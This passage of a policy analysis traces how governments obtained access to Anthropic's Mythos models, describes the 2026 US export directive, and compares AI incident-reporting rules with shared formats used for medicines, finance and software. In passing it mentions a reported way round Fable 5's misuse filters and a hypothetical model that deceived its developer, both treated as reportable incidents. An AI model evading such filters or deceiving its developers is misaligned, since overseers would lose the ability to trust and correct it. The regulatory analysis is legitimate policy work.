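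On 11 May, officials from MSIT, the foreign ministry, the intelligence service and several other bodies met Anthropic. Asia Business Daily's *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues* reports that MSIT asked the company to share information about vulnerabilities, the kind of evidence the Dutch had lacked. White House opposition to expanding Glasswing was an obstacle to getting the model, according to Digital Today's *South Korea's ICT ministry eyes access to Anthropic's Mythos*, which also mentions that Anthropic and the Korean government had no formal agreement.

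Korea got access in the same expansion as Japan, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June. According to Reuters, the ministry confirmed the next day that its internet security agency, KISA, was among them. KISA got the model by joining Anthropic's programme, as Samsung did, and not through any duty in Korea's AI Basic Act.

### Five months of talks with Brussels

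The EU asked for access to Mythos through the spring. In May, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* also quotes Regnier as saying the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August. By then, OpenAI had offered the Commission its own model.

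Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials planned to travel to San Francisco on 28 May to ask about access in person. That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree how ENISA would keep the model secure. Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes an ENISA source as saying that the access "has not yet been confirmed".

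By early June, the EU had held several meetings but made limited progress in getting details of the vulnerabilities, according to ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*.

Then, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners and put Claude Fable 5, which used the same underlying model with strong filters against misuse, on general sale. As a signatory of the Code, Anthropic would have had to send the AI Office a Model Report on Fable 5 by about 30 June. The AI Office may therefore have received detailed evidence about the underlying model while ENISA was still waiting for access to it.

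### The US directive of 12 June

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. It required a licence before the company let any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Breaking the order could bring criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

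Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers the letter cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

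Commerce had to use those powers in three new ways to apply them to a tester in London or Seoul. It treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas a 2025 rule had covered only a model's weights. It also treated using the model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown cites official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The firm also cites a bill in Congress that would give Commerce the power that, in the letter, Commerce assumed it already had. The third new use was to apply a rule about particular military users to every foreigner in the world.

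An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Members of Congress asked for its factual basis (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). In July, the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

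In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, as Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported, but he did not give the facts behind it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a way round Fable 5's filters. Usually the developer holds the evidence and tells the government about it, but here the roles were reversed. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had written a report on the technique, and the government had learned of it. Anthropic later tested the report's examples and found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 100 security experts and executives also told the government that the Mythos models were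 "not uniquely good" at this work.

### What the directive did to other governments

Allied governments got no exemption. Downing Street asked the White House for one and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The EU also took its case to Washington because Anthropic could no longer decide the matter. South Korea's KISA had been in Glasswing for less than two weeks, and the government in Seoul was still "assessing the situation" on 14 June, according to Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation*.

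The Next Web lists ENISA among the bodies that gained access to the model and then lost it, but the same article says the agency was only in talks days earlier. The second account fits better with The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*, which reports that ENISA was still due to discuss access with Anthropic on 18 June. The agency probably lost access it had been promised but had not yet received.

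Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview. About 200 organisations had received the preview by then, including the US government. It isn't clear whether the Japanese and Korean agencies that had joined on 2 June kept their access.

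Two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent another that let more than 100 American companies and institutions, along with their foreign employees, use Mythos 5, but no foreign government. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 did not. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the US government to expand Mythos 5 access to other American partners and partners abroad.

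IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that nobody designed the directive to cut Europe off. Export control was probably the only tool Commerce had available, and export rules by their nature apply to foreigners. That account of the motive seems right, because Americans lost the models too. But whatever the motive for the first letter, the second restored Mythos 5 to Americans first.

Washington also shaped what other governments received in ways other than the directive. Bessent had promised Japan its access a month earlier, and the White House had opposed widening Glasswing. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, without an order, according to Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). When the controls ended, Anthropic promised US agencies expanded early access to its most capable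 models, prompt notice of serious ways round its filters, and its threat reports ahead of publication. It made no matching promise to London, Brussels, Tokyo or Seoul in that post.

A home government has much less control over what a company has already published. Officials anywhere could still read the 244-page card and AISI's results on 13 June, even though the model had been withdrawn.

### September

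AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July, according to its later account of a security incident during those tests (AISI, 2026), so Britain had regained access within about a month of the controls ending. Anthropic then released the next model, Mythos 5.1, to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, although similar bodies in the United States had it, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. AISI had never before missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

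Later that month it happened again, and this time OpenAI would reportedly withhold a new model too (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The first of these articles mentions fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers, but that is how observers interpreted the decision, not a reason Anthropic gave. The June directive can't be the direct cause, because Commerce had withdrawn it two months earlier. The government might have made an informal request, as it did to OpenAI in June, but there is no evidence here that it did.

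ENISA, which had been without access, obtained Mythos 5 in the same weeks. On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that the agency had the model and was testing it, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). By then the Commission could legally demand access to models, although Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. Mythos 5.1 had come out nine days earlier, so the EU had obtained the previous version.

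The table gives the earliest date for which there is evidence. A government may have received something sooner without saying so.

| Government | Statement | Evidence | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Before 7 April, in private | Before 7 April, in briefings; its own tests on classified systems by 11 June | Mythos Preview by 11 June, probably much earlier |
| United Kingdom | By 10 April, probably before the announcement | Its own results by 10 April, published on 13 April | Mythos Preview by 10 April; Mythos 5 by July; not Mythos 5.1 before its release |
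| Germany | A few weeks before 7 April, in private | Conversations with the developers; the model card on 7 April | Not by 13 April |
| European Union | 7 April, in public; "certain information" in private by 17 April | The model card on 7 April; few details of vulnerabilities by early June | Offered at the end of May; Mythos 5 confirmed on 10 September |
| Japan | 7 April, in public | The model card and AISI's published results | Mythos Preview by 2 June |
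| South Korea | 7 April, in public | The model card; asked for details of vulnerabilities on 11 May | Mythos Preview by 3 June |

### Did the private notice matter?

One could argue that private notice hardly made a difference. Once Anthropic published, every government knew that such a model existed, and South Korea's appeal to 30,000 companies shows that a ministry could act on that alone. Germany is the best test, because it had private notice for weeks without access to the model. The BSI gained some understanding of how Mythos worked, but there is no sign that it used those weeks to repair anything the Dutch could not have repaired after 7 April.

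The model was also less unusual than it first appeared. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some sceptics saw GPT-5.5 as equal to Mythos on a range of hacking benchmarks. Japan had GPT-5.5 before it had Mythos, and ENISA had OpenAI's models before Anthropic's. A government that Anthropic kept waiting could get a similar tool from OpenAI, at least from May onwards.

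The argument for a head start is strong where the government had the model. The US found flaws in its classified networks, and Britain acted on its own results within three days of the announcement. But Britain had Mythos Preview at least 53 days before the Japanese minister announced access to it, and five months before the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5. During that time, an attacker with a comparable model could have attacked a government that had no such model to search for flaws.

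Some of the benefit would have spread anyway. When Microsoft or Apple repairs a flaw that Mythos found, the update goes to computers in Lyon and Busan as well as Seattle. But the update doesn't repair software that a bank or ministry wrote for itself. Katayama noted that Japanese institutions rely relatively heavily on systems they run on their own premises, and somebody has to test those one at a time. The wait until June was probably a real loss for those institutions.

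The size of the loss is hard to estimate without knowing how many flaws each government repaired before the others had the model, and how serious those flaws were. Warner's remark comes closest to such a figure, but it describes how fast the model got in, not how many flaws anyone has since repaired.

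## Can governments compare what they were told?

The European Commission and South Korea's MSIT could receive identical reports on the same morning and still fail to act together, because neither would know that the other had been told. Each might hesitate to make a company suspend a model if it expected to act alone.

### Why identical reports are not enough

A fact is common knowledge between two governments when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. A public announcement usually creates common knowledge. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, officials in Seoul knew about the model, knew that officials in Brussels had read the same news, and could assume that Brussels thought the same about Seoul. If a developer instead reports a finding to each government confidentially, both know the finding, but neither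 knows that the other does.

A small example shows why the other steps matter. Suppose the Commission and MSIT must each decide whether to order a company to withdraw a dangerous model. If both act, each gains 4 units. If only one acts, it loses 2, because its businesses lose a useful tool while attackers keep using the model elsewhere. A government that does nothing gets 0, whatever the other does.

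The Commission has the report and believes that MSIT will act if it has the report too. Call the chance that MSIT has it *p*. If the Commission acts, it gains 4 with probability *p* and loses 2 with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it gets

4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 2.

Acting is worth more than zero on average only if the chance *p* is greater than one third. If *p* is one half, acting is worth 1 on average. If *p* is one quarter, acting is worth −0.5, so the Commission does better to do nothing, even though MSIT may have the same report and be waiting for the same reason.

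So far the Commission has assumed that MSIT acts whenever it has the report. But MSIT faces the same calculation. If MSIT thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the Commission has the report, it will do nothing. The Commission would then lose 2 by acting, even if it were certain that MSIT had the report. The Commission therefore has to estimate both whether MSIT has the report and how likely MSIT thinks it is that the Commission has it.

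Governments using private messages can confirm what each other knows only one step at a time. If the Commission emails MSIT to say that it has the report, it can't be sure that anyone has read the email until it gets a reply, and MSIT can't be sure that the reply arrived. A conference call solves the problem because everyone on it hears at the same time that the others have the report.

Common knowledge doesn't guarantee action. If each government expects the other to do nothing, each is better off doing nothing, which yields 0, than acting alone, which yields −2. They still have to agree to act, but they can at least discuss it.

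The example fits measures that depend on several governments, such as withdrawing a model from most of its markets or timing a public warning so that attackers don't learn of a flaw before other countries have fixed it. It leaves out the many useful things a government can do alone. MSIT's request in April that companies check their security, for instance, was worth making whatever Brussels did.

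It also assumes that the report is correct and that both governments want the same thing. A government whose intelligence service hoped to exploit the flaw might prefer the others not to know. Adding governments makes the problem harder. Suppose there were four recipients and all of them had to act together for anyone to gain. If the chances that each of the other three had heard were equal and independent, each would have to exceed about 69% for the chance that all three had heard to exceed one third.

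### What an official could guess

An official can work out some of this from the laws. California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same way, so from January a report to one state will be strong evidence that the company owes one to the other, provided the model has a link to New York. In the March 2027 example of the altered weights, if Cal OES received its report on 16 March, it could reasonably assume that New York had received one by 4 March. A New York official who opened the report on 4 March could infer only that California would receive one by 16 March.

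Guessing whether Cal OES has heard about an incident is harder for the AI Office, because the EU's definition covers deaths that California's does not. Suppose the office receives a report of a death, and an official thinks there is a 50% chance that the incident fits California's definition, an 80% chance that the company would then file in California, and a 60% chance that it would have done so already. Multiplying these gives a 24% chance that Cal OES has heard. The percentages are invented, but none of the three doubts is unusual.

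Even if the official learned that MSIT had received a report, that might not show how serious the incident was. Under South Korea's draft notice, an incident can be a case in which a risk to life, physical safety or fundamental rights has actually occurred. The trade group BSA, in its comments on the draft (*「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안*, 2026), accepts that the ministry is aiming at serious incidents. But it points out that the Korean constitution protects many rights, including privacy, property and the choice of an occupation, and it fears that companies would end up reporting inaccurate outputs.

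If BSA is right, a report to MSIT could concern anything from a stolen model to a chatbot's wrong answer. A report to Cal OES would be more informative, because California's categories are narrower.

### Who may pass a report on

Section 22757.13, the part of California's SB 53 that governs reports, lets Cal OES and the attorney general send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". The text on Counsel Stack doesn't list foreign governments. The section doesn't expressly forbid sending them a report, but a cautious lawyer would read the list as excluding everyone not on it. "State agencies" most naturally means California's own, so New York may be excluded too. Before sending a report, the two offices must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

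A foreign official couldn't get the report through a public-records request either, because the section exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from the California Public Records Act.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also give the governor and legislature a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The Hugging Face break-in might not appear in the report, because Cal OES decided the break-in fell below the threshold.

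Capability findings are harder to pass on than incidents because the section's list of what the state may transmit doesn't include internal-use summaries. Cal OES must restrict those summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Arnold and Llerena call such restrictions confusing because assessments of unreleased models are among the most likely sources of national security information, and the federal government is usually better placed than a state to use it.

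An incident report could still reach another country indirectly. Cal OES could send it to a federal agency, and the section sets no rule for what that agency may do with it. But officials at both agencies would have to choose to pass it on.

New York's regulator has more freedom to share reports than California's. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, the DFS office may send incident reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. It may also send internal-use summaries, so it could pass on a capability finding that California would have to keep to itself. It may consider factors such as the severity of the incident, any continuing risk and the need to coordinate with other agencies.

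The definitions in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the act that created the section, don't include "governmental entities". The legislators probably had American agencies in mind, but the wording doesn't rule out the AI Office or MSIT. New York exempts any report it passes on from its own freedom-of-information law, but local rules on access to documents would apply to a copy in Brussels or Seoul.

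Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission and national authorities to protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets, source code and anything that bears on national security. Recital 167, which explains the purpose of these rules, links them to "trustful and constructive cooperation" between EU and national authorities.

Article 78(5) extends that cooperation beyond the EU. The Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with the regulatory authorities of another country if:

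- the exchange is necessary;
- it complies with the relevant international and trade agreements;
- the two sides have an arrangement, bilateral or multilateral, that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

The term "regulatory authorities" may not cover every relevant body. MSIT would easily qualify. DFS is a regulator, but only for one American state, and Cal OES is an emergency-services agency. The British AISI and the American CAISI may understand a technical report better than any of them, but they test models and don't regulate companies. Even with a confidentiality arrangement in place, the Commission might have to send a report to a British ministry and rely on the ministry to pass it to AISI.

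In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena urged the United States and its close allies to share selected information about AI incidents, and said the EU could legally do so under Article 78(5). They expected the AI Office to receive information useful to American public safety and cybersecurity well before most American laws produced any. They also mentioned the upfront cost of setting up a system for sharing it, so they evidently didn't think the United States had one with the EU.

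In an emergency, the AI Office might rely on Article 78(4). Under that paragraph, the confidentiality rules do not affect the authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". The office could try to use it to tell the South Korean government that an intruder had copied a model's weights, without sending the company's file. But the paragraph preserves powers that officials already have under other rules, and "cross-border" may mean only between EU countries.

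Article 78 also makes old reports harder to compare, because authorities must delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. If the Korean government wanted to check an old report against the one the AI Office received, the AI Office might no longer have its copy.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has no article headed confidentiality or information sharing, according to the list of articles in the version that the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) promulgated in January. Article 22 covers international cooperation and support for companies expanding overseas. A secrecy rule could still appear under another heading, and Korean civil servants have a general duty to protect official secrets. It is therefore unclear from the headings whether the ministry could freely send a developer's report to Brussels.

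The table shows where the three other offices could send an incident report.

| Sender | To California | To New York | To the EU | To South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | – | Probably not, unless "state agencies" includes those of other states | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| New York (from January 2027) | Yes, if the DFS office chooses | – | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| European Union | Only under a confidentiality arrangement, and only if Cal OES counts as a regulatory authority | Only under a confidentiality arrangement, and only if a state regulator counts | – | Only under a confidentiality arrangement |

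New York can probably tell California about an incident, but the reverse may not be true. This matters less because New York's deadline is shorter. In the example of the altered weights, DFS could alert California on 4 March, twelve days before the company had to.

In June, the British government and the EU asked the US government for access to Anthropic's models, which is quite different from one regulator showing another a developer's confidential report.

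### Telling each regulator who else has heard

The developer knows which governments it has told and could list them in each report. The confidentiality rules above are aimed at officials. Article 78 also binds any other person "involved in the application" of the AI Act, but only for information they obtain while carrying out tasks under the Act, which would hardly cover a company's knowledge of its own filings. There may be exceptions. For example, police investigating a theft might ask the company not to reveal that it had contacted them.

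The reporting rules described so far don't require such a list. It is not among the four items an incident report must include in California and New York. The EU Code has no separate item for it either, although a company could mention other regulators when it describes its response. BSA's account of South Korea's draft doesn't mention one.

New York's registration form comes a little closer to helping governments compare reports. Under S. 8828, a large developer must give its business names, office addresses, major owners and three contacts. One of those contacts must answer inquiries from DFS "or other governmental entities", so an official elsewhere could ask that person which other governments the developer had told. The official would first need the contact's name, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that DFS will leave contact details out of its published list of registered developers.

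In one case, New York would also know exactly what another government had received. A developer that follows an approved federal reporting standard instead of New York's must send DFS copies of its federal incident reports at the same time as it files the originals. California may also accept a federal standard, but Section 22757.13 does not require copies, so Cal OES might receive nothing from a company that chose the federal standard. Neither state requires copies of reports made to foreign governments.

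Arnold and Llerena suggest asking how quickly a developer alerted the affected parties and, in future, law enforcement. Asking how quickly it alerted other regulators would be a small addition.

New York could take that step most easily, since DFS can add reporting requirements by regulation. DFS also decides what information the registration form must contain. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that Cal OES has no such broad power to add requirements. Cal OES could probably add a voluntary question to its own form but might not be able to require an answer. MSIT could add a line to its notice before adopting it.

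The AI Office would have to be more careful, since Article 78(2) lets authorities request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers. A company could object that its Korean filings don't meet that test. The office could answer that it can't judge how urgently to warn others without knowing whom the company has already warned.

Writing the list would take a few minutes, since it needs only each agency's name, the date and a reference number. Keeping it current would take slightly more work. In the example of the altered weights, the company reports first to MSIT in Seoul, then to New York, Brussels and finally Cal OES in Sacramento. If each report named only the agencies that had already been told, MSIT would get an empty list and Cal OES would get the complete one. Telling every earlier recipient about each later report would take 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 extra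 messages.

The company could instead name all four agencies in its first report to each and confirm after the last filing. Confirming would take three messages, one each to Seoul, New York and Brussels. The company could include two of them in follow-up reports that South Korea's draft and the EU Code require anyway, though Brussels might then not receive its confirmation until 3 April.

If the company sent all four agencies the same list, and stated in it that all four had received it, the agencies would come close to common knowledge. Each official would know what the others had been told, and would know that the others knew this too. The AI Office's guess about California would rise from 24% to near certainty if its officials trusted the company. They could check by asking Cal OES a yes-or-no question, if Cal OES felt free to answer.

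The company would probably worry more about the legal risk than the paperwork. By telling New York that it had reported to California, it would concede that it thought the incident met a definition the two states share. If it left California off the list, New York might ask why. The list would draw attention to a doubtful judgement, though a company could explain a sound one. That would help governments, but it is also a good reason to expect few companies to volunteer the list.

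### Would companies write less?

A company that writes to one regulator can choose its words for that regulator, but if the report may later reach three other governments, its lawyers have to write for whichever reader might do the company the most harm. They could legally cut much of the report, since California and New York require only a short statement. They would probably first cut the details that other governments most need, such as how an intruder got in or what instructions made a model misbehave. After the export-control directive of June 2026, an American company might also worry about describing a hacking technique in a document that could end up abroad.

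This is a serious objection to sharing. Arnold and Llerena accept that companies need clear rules on confidentiality, and they suggest letting companies anonymise and combine reports so that nobody is punished for finding a problem. They would also set minimum standards for risk assessments, to limit the incentive BSA described for companies to assess less. But they argue that most of the work behind a report is done by the time it exists. If the report then stays with a state agency that has little power to act on it, the public gains little from it.

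Confidentiality agreements would deal with one of the company's fears, that a rival or a journalist might get hold of the report. They would do less to protect the company from enforcement, because officials in Brussels could keep a Korean report secret and still open an investigation based on it. Governments could agree to use shared reports only to protect the public, and to base any fine on evidence gathered separately. Article 78(5) doesn't require that, though, and a regulator might find it hard to ignore what it knew.

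Removing names from reports often wouldn't hide the company, because California's law covers so few that an official could guess which one a report concerned. A bigger problem is that officials need names and dates to tell whether two reports describe the same event. Suppose California and the EU each sent the US government an anonymous account of a model that had deceived its developer in the spring. US officials couldn't tell whether there had been one incident or two. Anonymised reports can show whether a type of incident is becoming more common, but they can't help governments respond together to one that is still under way.

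Each government could tell the others only that it had received a report, from which company, about which model and on what date, and leave them to ask the company for the rest. The Commission did part of this publicly when it reportedly confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report. A company would have little reason to shorten a report if other governments would learn only these details from it. Governments would know that they had all been told, which is enough to start discussing joint action, but they still couldn't tell whether the company had given each of them the same account.

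## Would a single common report remove the inconsistencies?

If the San Francisco company could send one report to Brussels, Sacramento, Albany and Seoul, officials in all four places would at least be working from the same text. Drug companies already send the same structured report of a side effect to regulators on several continents, and since September 2026 software makers have filed a single notice for much of the EU. AI law offers only a limited version of this, and only inside the United States.

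### What California and New York already allow

SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers can follow instead of California's own rules on reporting incidents. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the federal rules must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. Once a developer declares to Cal OES that it will use the federal rules, following them satisfies the state's rules and breaking them violates SB 53. Non-binding federal guidance could therefore become enforceable in California against any company that opted in. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the federal rules stop meeting the conditions.

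New York's clause is similar, apart from the requirement to send DFS copies. After Governor Hochul signed the final Act in March 2026, the law firm Davis Polk wrote that no such federal incident-reporting standard existed. Unless a federal agency has issued one since, neither state has anything to designate.

One report could serve for both states only if the federal rule satisfied the stricter one. If Congress set a ten-day deadline, California could accept it because its own deadline is fifteen days, but New York would probably have to refuse because it gives developers only 72 hours.

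A report to a foreign government could not satisfy either clause, since both refer only to federal rules. But a federal agency could publish guidance that copied the EU's reporting rules, and a state could then designate that guidance. The agency would have to make two changes before New York could call the guidance equivalent. It would have to add the states' deception category, which has no equivalent in the EU's definition of a serious incident, and shorten the ten days that the Code of Practice allows for reporting a death.

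The clauses would do little to simplify reporting of the hacking finding. California's clause covers the section of its law on incident reports, but a different section requires the internal-use summaries. Davis Polk describes New York's clause as an alternative for incident reporting too. Even under a federal standard, the company would probably still have to send both states their summaries.

### The OECD's form for AI incidents

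The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published a form that any government could use. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible items from four sources, one of them a database of product recalls, and kept 29. Seven are compulsory:

- a title;
- a description;
- how the AI system relates to the incident;
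- who is reporting;
- supporting material;
- severity;
- the type of harm.

The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the company that developed it are all optional, so a report can be valid without identifying the model. This makes sense for a form that anyone may fill in, because a person harmed by a chatbot may not know which model it runs on. Regulators who wanted to compare developers' reports would need to make those items compulsory, which the framework allows.

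The form handles capability findings better than the American incident rules. Its severity scale starts at "hazard", which covers circumstances in the development or use of AI that could plausibly lead to harm, so the San Francisco hacking test would fit. However, the company would have to attach supporting material, and one optional item is the steps to reproduce the incident, which for a hacking test are instructions for an attack.

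Perset and colleagues meant the framework to complement national rules and encouraged authorities to test it. They also planned for the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, a public database built from news coverage, to accept reports in this format. There is little sign that regulators use the framework to receive reports from developers. The EU, California and New York have their own forms, and South Korea is drafting its own. The framework's 29 items don't include a case number or a list of the authorities that have received the report.

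### Medicines: one number for each case

Drug companies have had a shared report format, called E2B, since 1997. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug makers from the United States, the EU, Japan and elsewhere agree on technical rules. An E2B report describes what happened to one patient. To be valid, it needs at least an identifiable patient, an identifiable person reporting, a suspect drug and an adverse event.

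Suppose a patient in France has a seizure after taking a new drug. The company numbers the case FR-company-12345, using the country, its own name and its internal case number, and sends the report to regulators in Europe, the United States and Japan. Anyone who passes the case on electronically can add their own number but must keep the original. Each version also carries the date and time it was created, to the second, so an official with two copies can tell which is newer.

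The company keeps the same number when the facts change. If it learns that the seizure was less serious than it first thought, it sends an updated report instead of cancelling the old one, according to ICH's *E2B(R3) Q&As* (2025). It cancels a report only if the whole report turns out to be void.

E2B can also record legal differences between countries. The sender answers yes or no to whether the case meets its local rules for an urgent report, and the guide warns recipients elsewhere that the answer may not apply under their own law. The sender can also enter a code for why a field is empty. "Unknown" means that an answer exists but the sender doesn't know it, and "masked" means that the sender has the information but is withholding it for privacy, security or another reason. Similar codes could help an AI regulator interpret a report that doesn't mention whether an intruder copied a model's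 weights. The company may not have checked, may have checked without finding out, or may prefer not to say.

Even with a common format, regulators publish their own regional guides because their laws differ, and a global company must follow each guide, according to ICH's training slides (2026). Adoption was also slow. ICH published the current version in 2013. The EU stopped accepting the previous one in June 2022, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) planned to do the same for its main side-effect database in 2026.

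Case numbers have not prevented duplicates either. *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* (Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) found that 901 of the 2,297 reports in twelve FDA drug-safety reviews, or 39%, belonged to groups describing the same event in the same patient. These reports formed 237 groups, so 664 of them were surplus. The reports within a group agreed on all seven details that the researchers compared, including the patient's age, the suspect drug and the coded description of the event, in only 16% of the groups.

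The researchers chose a convenient sample, so 39% isn't an estimate for side-effect reports in general. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases*, a review of earlier studies, gives a rate of 2.5% in the World Health Organization's global database for reports from 2000 to 2010.

Many of the FDA duplicates seem to come from copying. Information from other regulators' databases appeared in 42% of them, compared with 11% of the other reports. Several companies that sell the same drug may each find the same case in a European database or a medical journal and send it to the FDA. A company that takes the case from a journal article gives it a new number because it never received the original electronic report. Van Stekelenborg et al. (2022) warn that the copies diverge and could conceivably lead to different safety decisions.

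An AI model usually has one developer, so this kind of copying should be less common. But a developer and a victim may report the same event separately. In July 2026, Hugging Face reported a break-in to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. E2B has a field for linking related reports by number, which would suit a case like this. Somebody would first have to realise that the reports were related, though.

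### Finance: shared fields and separate rules

Banks face a problem closer to the AI developer's, because a bank may have to report one cyberattack to several financial authorities. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, designed a common format for these reports. Its *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) defines 87 items. Authorities can treat 39 as optional, and the other 48 are essential at one or more stages of reporting. A bank files an initial report, intermediate reports and a final report, and each report after the first has a place for what has changed since the previous one.

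FIRE leaves reporting triggers and deadlines to each authority. It has a field for what triggered the report, so two authorities could receive reports in the same format that give different legal reasons for filing. The FSB can't require any authority to adopt the format, and it doesn't collect the reports.

Agreeing on the fields seems to have been fairly easy. The working group estimated that more than 80% of the items would take little or moderate effort to design, and it finished the project in 18 months. Adoption is less certain. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, published a summary, *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026), ten months after the format appeared. The summary names no authority that has adopted the format. The FSB plans a workshop in 2027 to review how firms and authorities have used the format.

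A bank can still use FIRE as a master record and copy the answers into each authority's form. An AI developer could do the same without waiting for any government to agree. A common form would also help officials if they exchanged reports. They would need six tables to convert directly between four forms, one for each pair, but only four tables if each form converted to a common one. With Illinois's form as a fifth, the numbers would be ten and five.

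### Software: one notice through one platform

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act replaces separate notices to national authorities with a single filing. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says that since 11 September 2026, makers of hardware and software sold in the EU have had to report both severe security incidents and any product flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

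The manufacturer files on a platform run by ENISA. The notice goes simultaneously to ENISA and to the computer security response team of one member state, usually the one where the manufacturer has its main establishment. That team passes it to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is available. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) sets out three stages: an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report later. The platform carries answers forward from one stage to the next, so the manufacturer can update them.

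The national team can delay sharing a notice if spreading it would create a greater security risk. In rarer cases, the manufacturer can mark its 72-hour notice so that ENISA receives only part of it until the national team releases the rest. A common filing therefore doesn't have to give every recipient all the information at once.

According to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the Act, the platform opened on schedule but with two gaps. Companies' own systems can't connect to it, so somebody has to enter each notice in a browser. ENISA has also postponed voluntary reporting and hasn't set a new date. Companies were to use it for near misses and for flaws nobody had yet exploited. If a model like Mythos found a flaw in a company's product before any attacker did, the company would have no duty to report it and, for now, couldn't use the platform to report it voluntarily.

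It is too early to judge how well the platform shares the notices it receives. ENISA's first report on trends is due by September 2028, and until then outsiders may not know how many notices have come in or how quickly national teams have passed them on.

ENISA's platform can serve 27 countries because one EU regulation gives them all the same triggers and deadlines. Even so, Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes that many manufacturers also come under NIS2, a separate EU cybersecurity law, so their reporting duties overlap. The EU, California, New York and South Korea share no law on which to build a similar platform.

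### What a common format could fix

The table applies these precedents to problems from the earlier examples: the altered weights of March 2027, the hacking test and the incidents of 2026.

| Problem | What a common format could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Sacramento's report dates the discovery 1 March and Seoul's dates it 2 March | Record one time, with its time zone | Nothing |
| Translators confuse "critical" with "serious" | Give each legal term its own code | Officials still have to know what each term covers |
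| Officials can't tell whether two reports describe one event | Give the event a shared number | Victims and customers may file without knowing the number |
| New York never learns that the intruder copied the weights | Number each version and list the changes | New York doesn't require a second report |
| Seoul hears 14 days before Sacramento | Nothing | The deadlines differ |
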